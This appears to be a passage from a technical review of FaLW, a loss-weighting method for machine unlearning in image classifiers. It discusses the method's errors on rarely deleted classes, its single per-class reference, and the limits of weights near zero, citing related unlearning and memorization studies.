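SFRon, which Huang and colleagues published in 2024, already weighted each example, and FaLW replaced that weight with its own. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) describes the original weight as inversely scaled by the example's loss, so an example counts for less once the model predicts it badly. The original weight doesn't account for what is normal in a class. But on Tiny-ImageNet with 20% and 50% deleted, SFRon with its own weight had average gaps of 0.83 and 0.90,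 nearly the same as FaLW's 0.79 and 0.85, so the class statistics may add little in some settings.

### Classes with few deletions

FaLW still over-forgets images from classes with few deletions. Yu and colleagues tested it with and without the balance factor on two very uneven forget sets, each 30% of CIFAR-100. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between FaLW's forget accuracy and the retrained model's, with classes grouped by how many of their images were deleted.

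| Exponent $\gamma$ | Balance factor | All forget images | Most deletions | Middle group | Fewest deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | No | +0.18 | +0.51 | −9.98 | −12.19 |
| 3/2 | Yes | +0.20 | +0.69 | −8.04 | −9.46 |
| 2 | No | +1.08 | +1.22 | −12.56 | −18.76 |
| 2 | Yes | +1.14 | +1.33 | −10.71 | −13.04 |

The balance factor removes between a fifth and a third of the error on the rarest classes and barely increases the error on the others. But an error of 9 to 13 points remains on the rarest classes. These figures may be noisy, because the two groups with fewer deletions hold about 5% of the forget set or less.

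The weighting rule makes some of this error likely. The retrained model recognises deleted images from these classes about as well as unseen images of the same class, and FaLW's weight is still above zero at that level of recognition. A higher $B_i$ makes the weight fall faster below the mean but also increases the forgetting pressure just above it.

### One average for a whole class

FaLW uses the same mean for every image in a class, but a retrained model can classify one deleted bee image with high confidence and misclassify another. *Attribute-to-Delete* calls the lack of a separate reference for each example the "missing targets" problem. In its tests with SCRUB, the outputs for different forget images came closest to the retrained models' outputs at different times, and further training then pushed many of them too far.

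There is good evidence that images within a class differ this much. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained 4,000 ResNet-50 networks, each on a random 70% of CIFAR-100, which is like retraining after deleting a random 30%. For each image, they compared how often networks trained with and without it classified it correctly. The difference was at least 0.25 for 18,099 of the 50,000 images. Within the class "bee", they show images with differences near 0, 0.5 and 1. A difference near 1 means that networks almost always classify the image correctly if they trained on it and almost never otherwise.

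In the earlier example, the class has a mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.2. If the retrained model gives an easy image 0.95, an unlearned model that also gives it 0.95 is already correct, but FaLW assigns the image a weight of 1.94 and pushes it down hard, which causes over-forgetting. If the retrained model gives a hard image 0.10, the weight has already dropped to about 0.1 when the image reaches 0.30, so forgetting slows too early and the image is under-forgotten. These errors can cancel in forget accuracy, so FaLW's close match to the retrained model is not a test of the assumption.

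The mean and spread also describe many classes poorly. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and measured how often they recognised each image left out of training. Most classes had a large group of easy, regular images and a tail of rare or ambiguous ones. Suppose 70% of a class's held-out images have a probability of 0.95 and the other 30% have 0.10. The mean is then about 0.70 and the spread 0.39. An easy image that has fallen from 0.95 to 0.50 still has a weight of 0.54, because the spread is so wide that 0.50 is not unusual for the class.

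Yu and colleagues replaced the normal distribution with a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The average gap rose from 0.33 to 1.06 points on CIFAR-100 and from 0.35 to 0.91 on Tiny-ImageNet. They attribute the increase to errors in estimating the distribution, which made the weights erratic. A better-fitting distribution would still give every image in the class the same reference.

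Estimating a separate reference for each image is possible but expensive. *Attribute-to-Delete* starts from the original model's output on an image $x$ and subtracts the estimated effect of each deleted example:

$$h(x) = f_x(\theta_o) - \sum_{i \in D_f} \beta_i(x)$$

Here $\beta_i(x)$ estimates how much training on example $i$ changes the output on $x$. The estimates for CIFAR-10 came from between 1,000 and 40,000 models, each trained on a random subset of the data. The same estimates can be used for many deletion requests. Some approximations need less compute but perform worse.

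FaLW's reference takes much less computation, but it requires held-out images for every class. With ten images in a class and a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the class mean is about 0.06. Yu and colleagues say the method's main limitation is its reliance on extra data, particularly where data is scarce or sensitive.

### What a weight near zero leaves unchanged

FaLW's weight never becomes negative, so it can stop the push from a wrong label but cannot reverse it. If one large update lowers an image's true-class probability from 0.95 to 0.20 when the correct value is 0.60, the weight drops to 0.04 and the image's own loss does nothing to raise the probability again, so any recovery has to come from the retain examples. A soft label with 0.60 on the true class would give a gradient of $0.20 - 0.60 = -0.40$ on the true logit, and training would raise it again. The estimated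 targets in *Attribute-to-Delete* and Dolgova and Stich's local teacher have this advantage, provided the estimates are good.

Giving an image a weight of zero also does not stop updates on other images from changing the model's output for it. In Dolgova and Stich's linear analysis, an example's logit moves with those of similar forget examples even when the example contributes nothing to the loss.

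*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* reports this problem in a language model. The researchers fine-tuned PaLM 2 on data that included 100 random strings, then unlearned the strings. They left a string out of the updates once its log-probability fell below its average under models that had never trained on it. This is stricter than FaLW, since each string had its own reference and its weight dropped straight to zero. Many of the strings kept losing probability anyway. The researchers suggest that the model was learning to give any random string a high loss. When they stopped, with more than half of the strings excluded, a per-example membership attack was still right more than 75% of the time. Random strings may be an unusually difficult case because they are all of one kind. FaLW also trains on retain examples, which should limit the damage.

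The weights also leave the wrong labels unchanged, so probability still moves to arbitrary classes instead of similar-looking ones. Yu and colleagues offer some evidence that FaLW damages the features less than SalUn does. In a two-dimensional map of six CIFAR-100 classes, FaLW kept the deleted images near their original classes, as retraining did, while SalUn moved them far away. However, their membership score mostly mirrors forget accuracy, so it provides little evidence about whether FaLW also prevents a confidence collapse.
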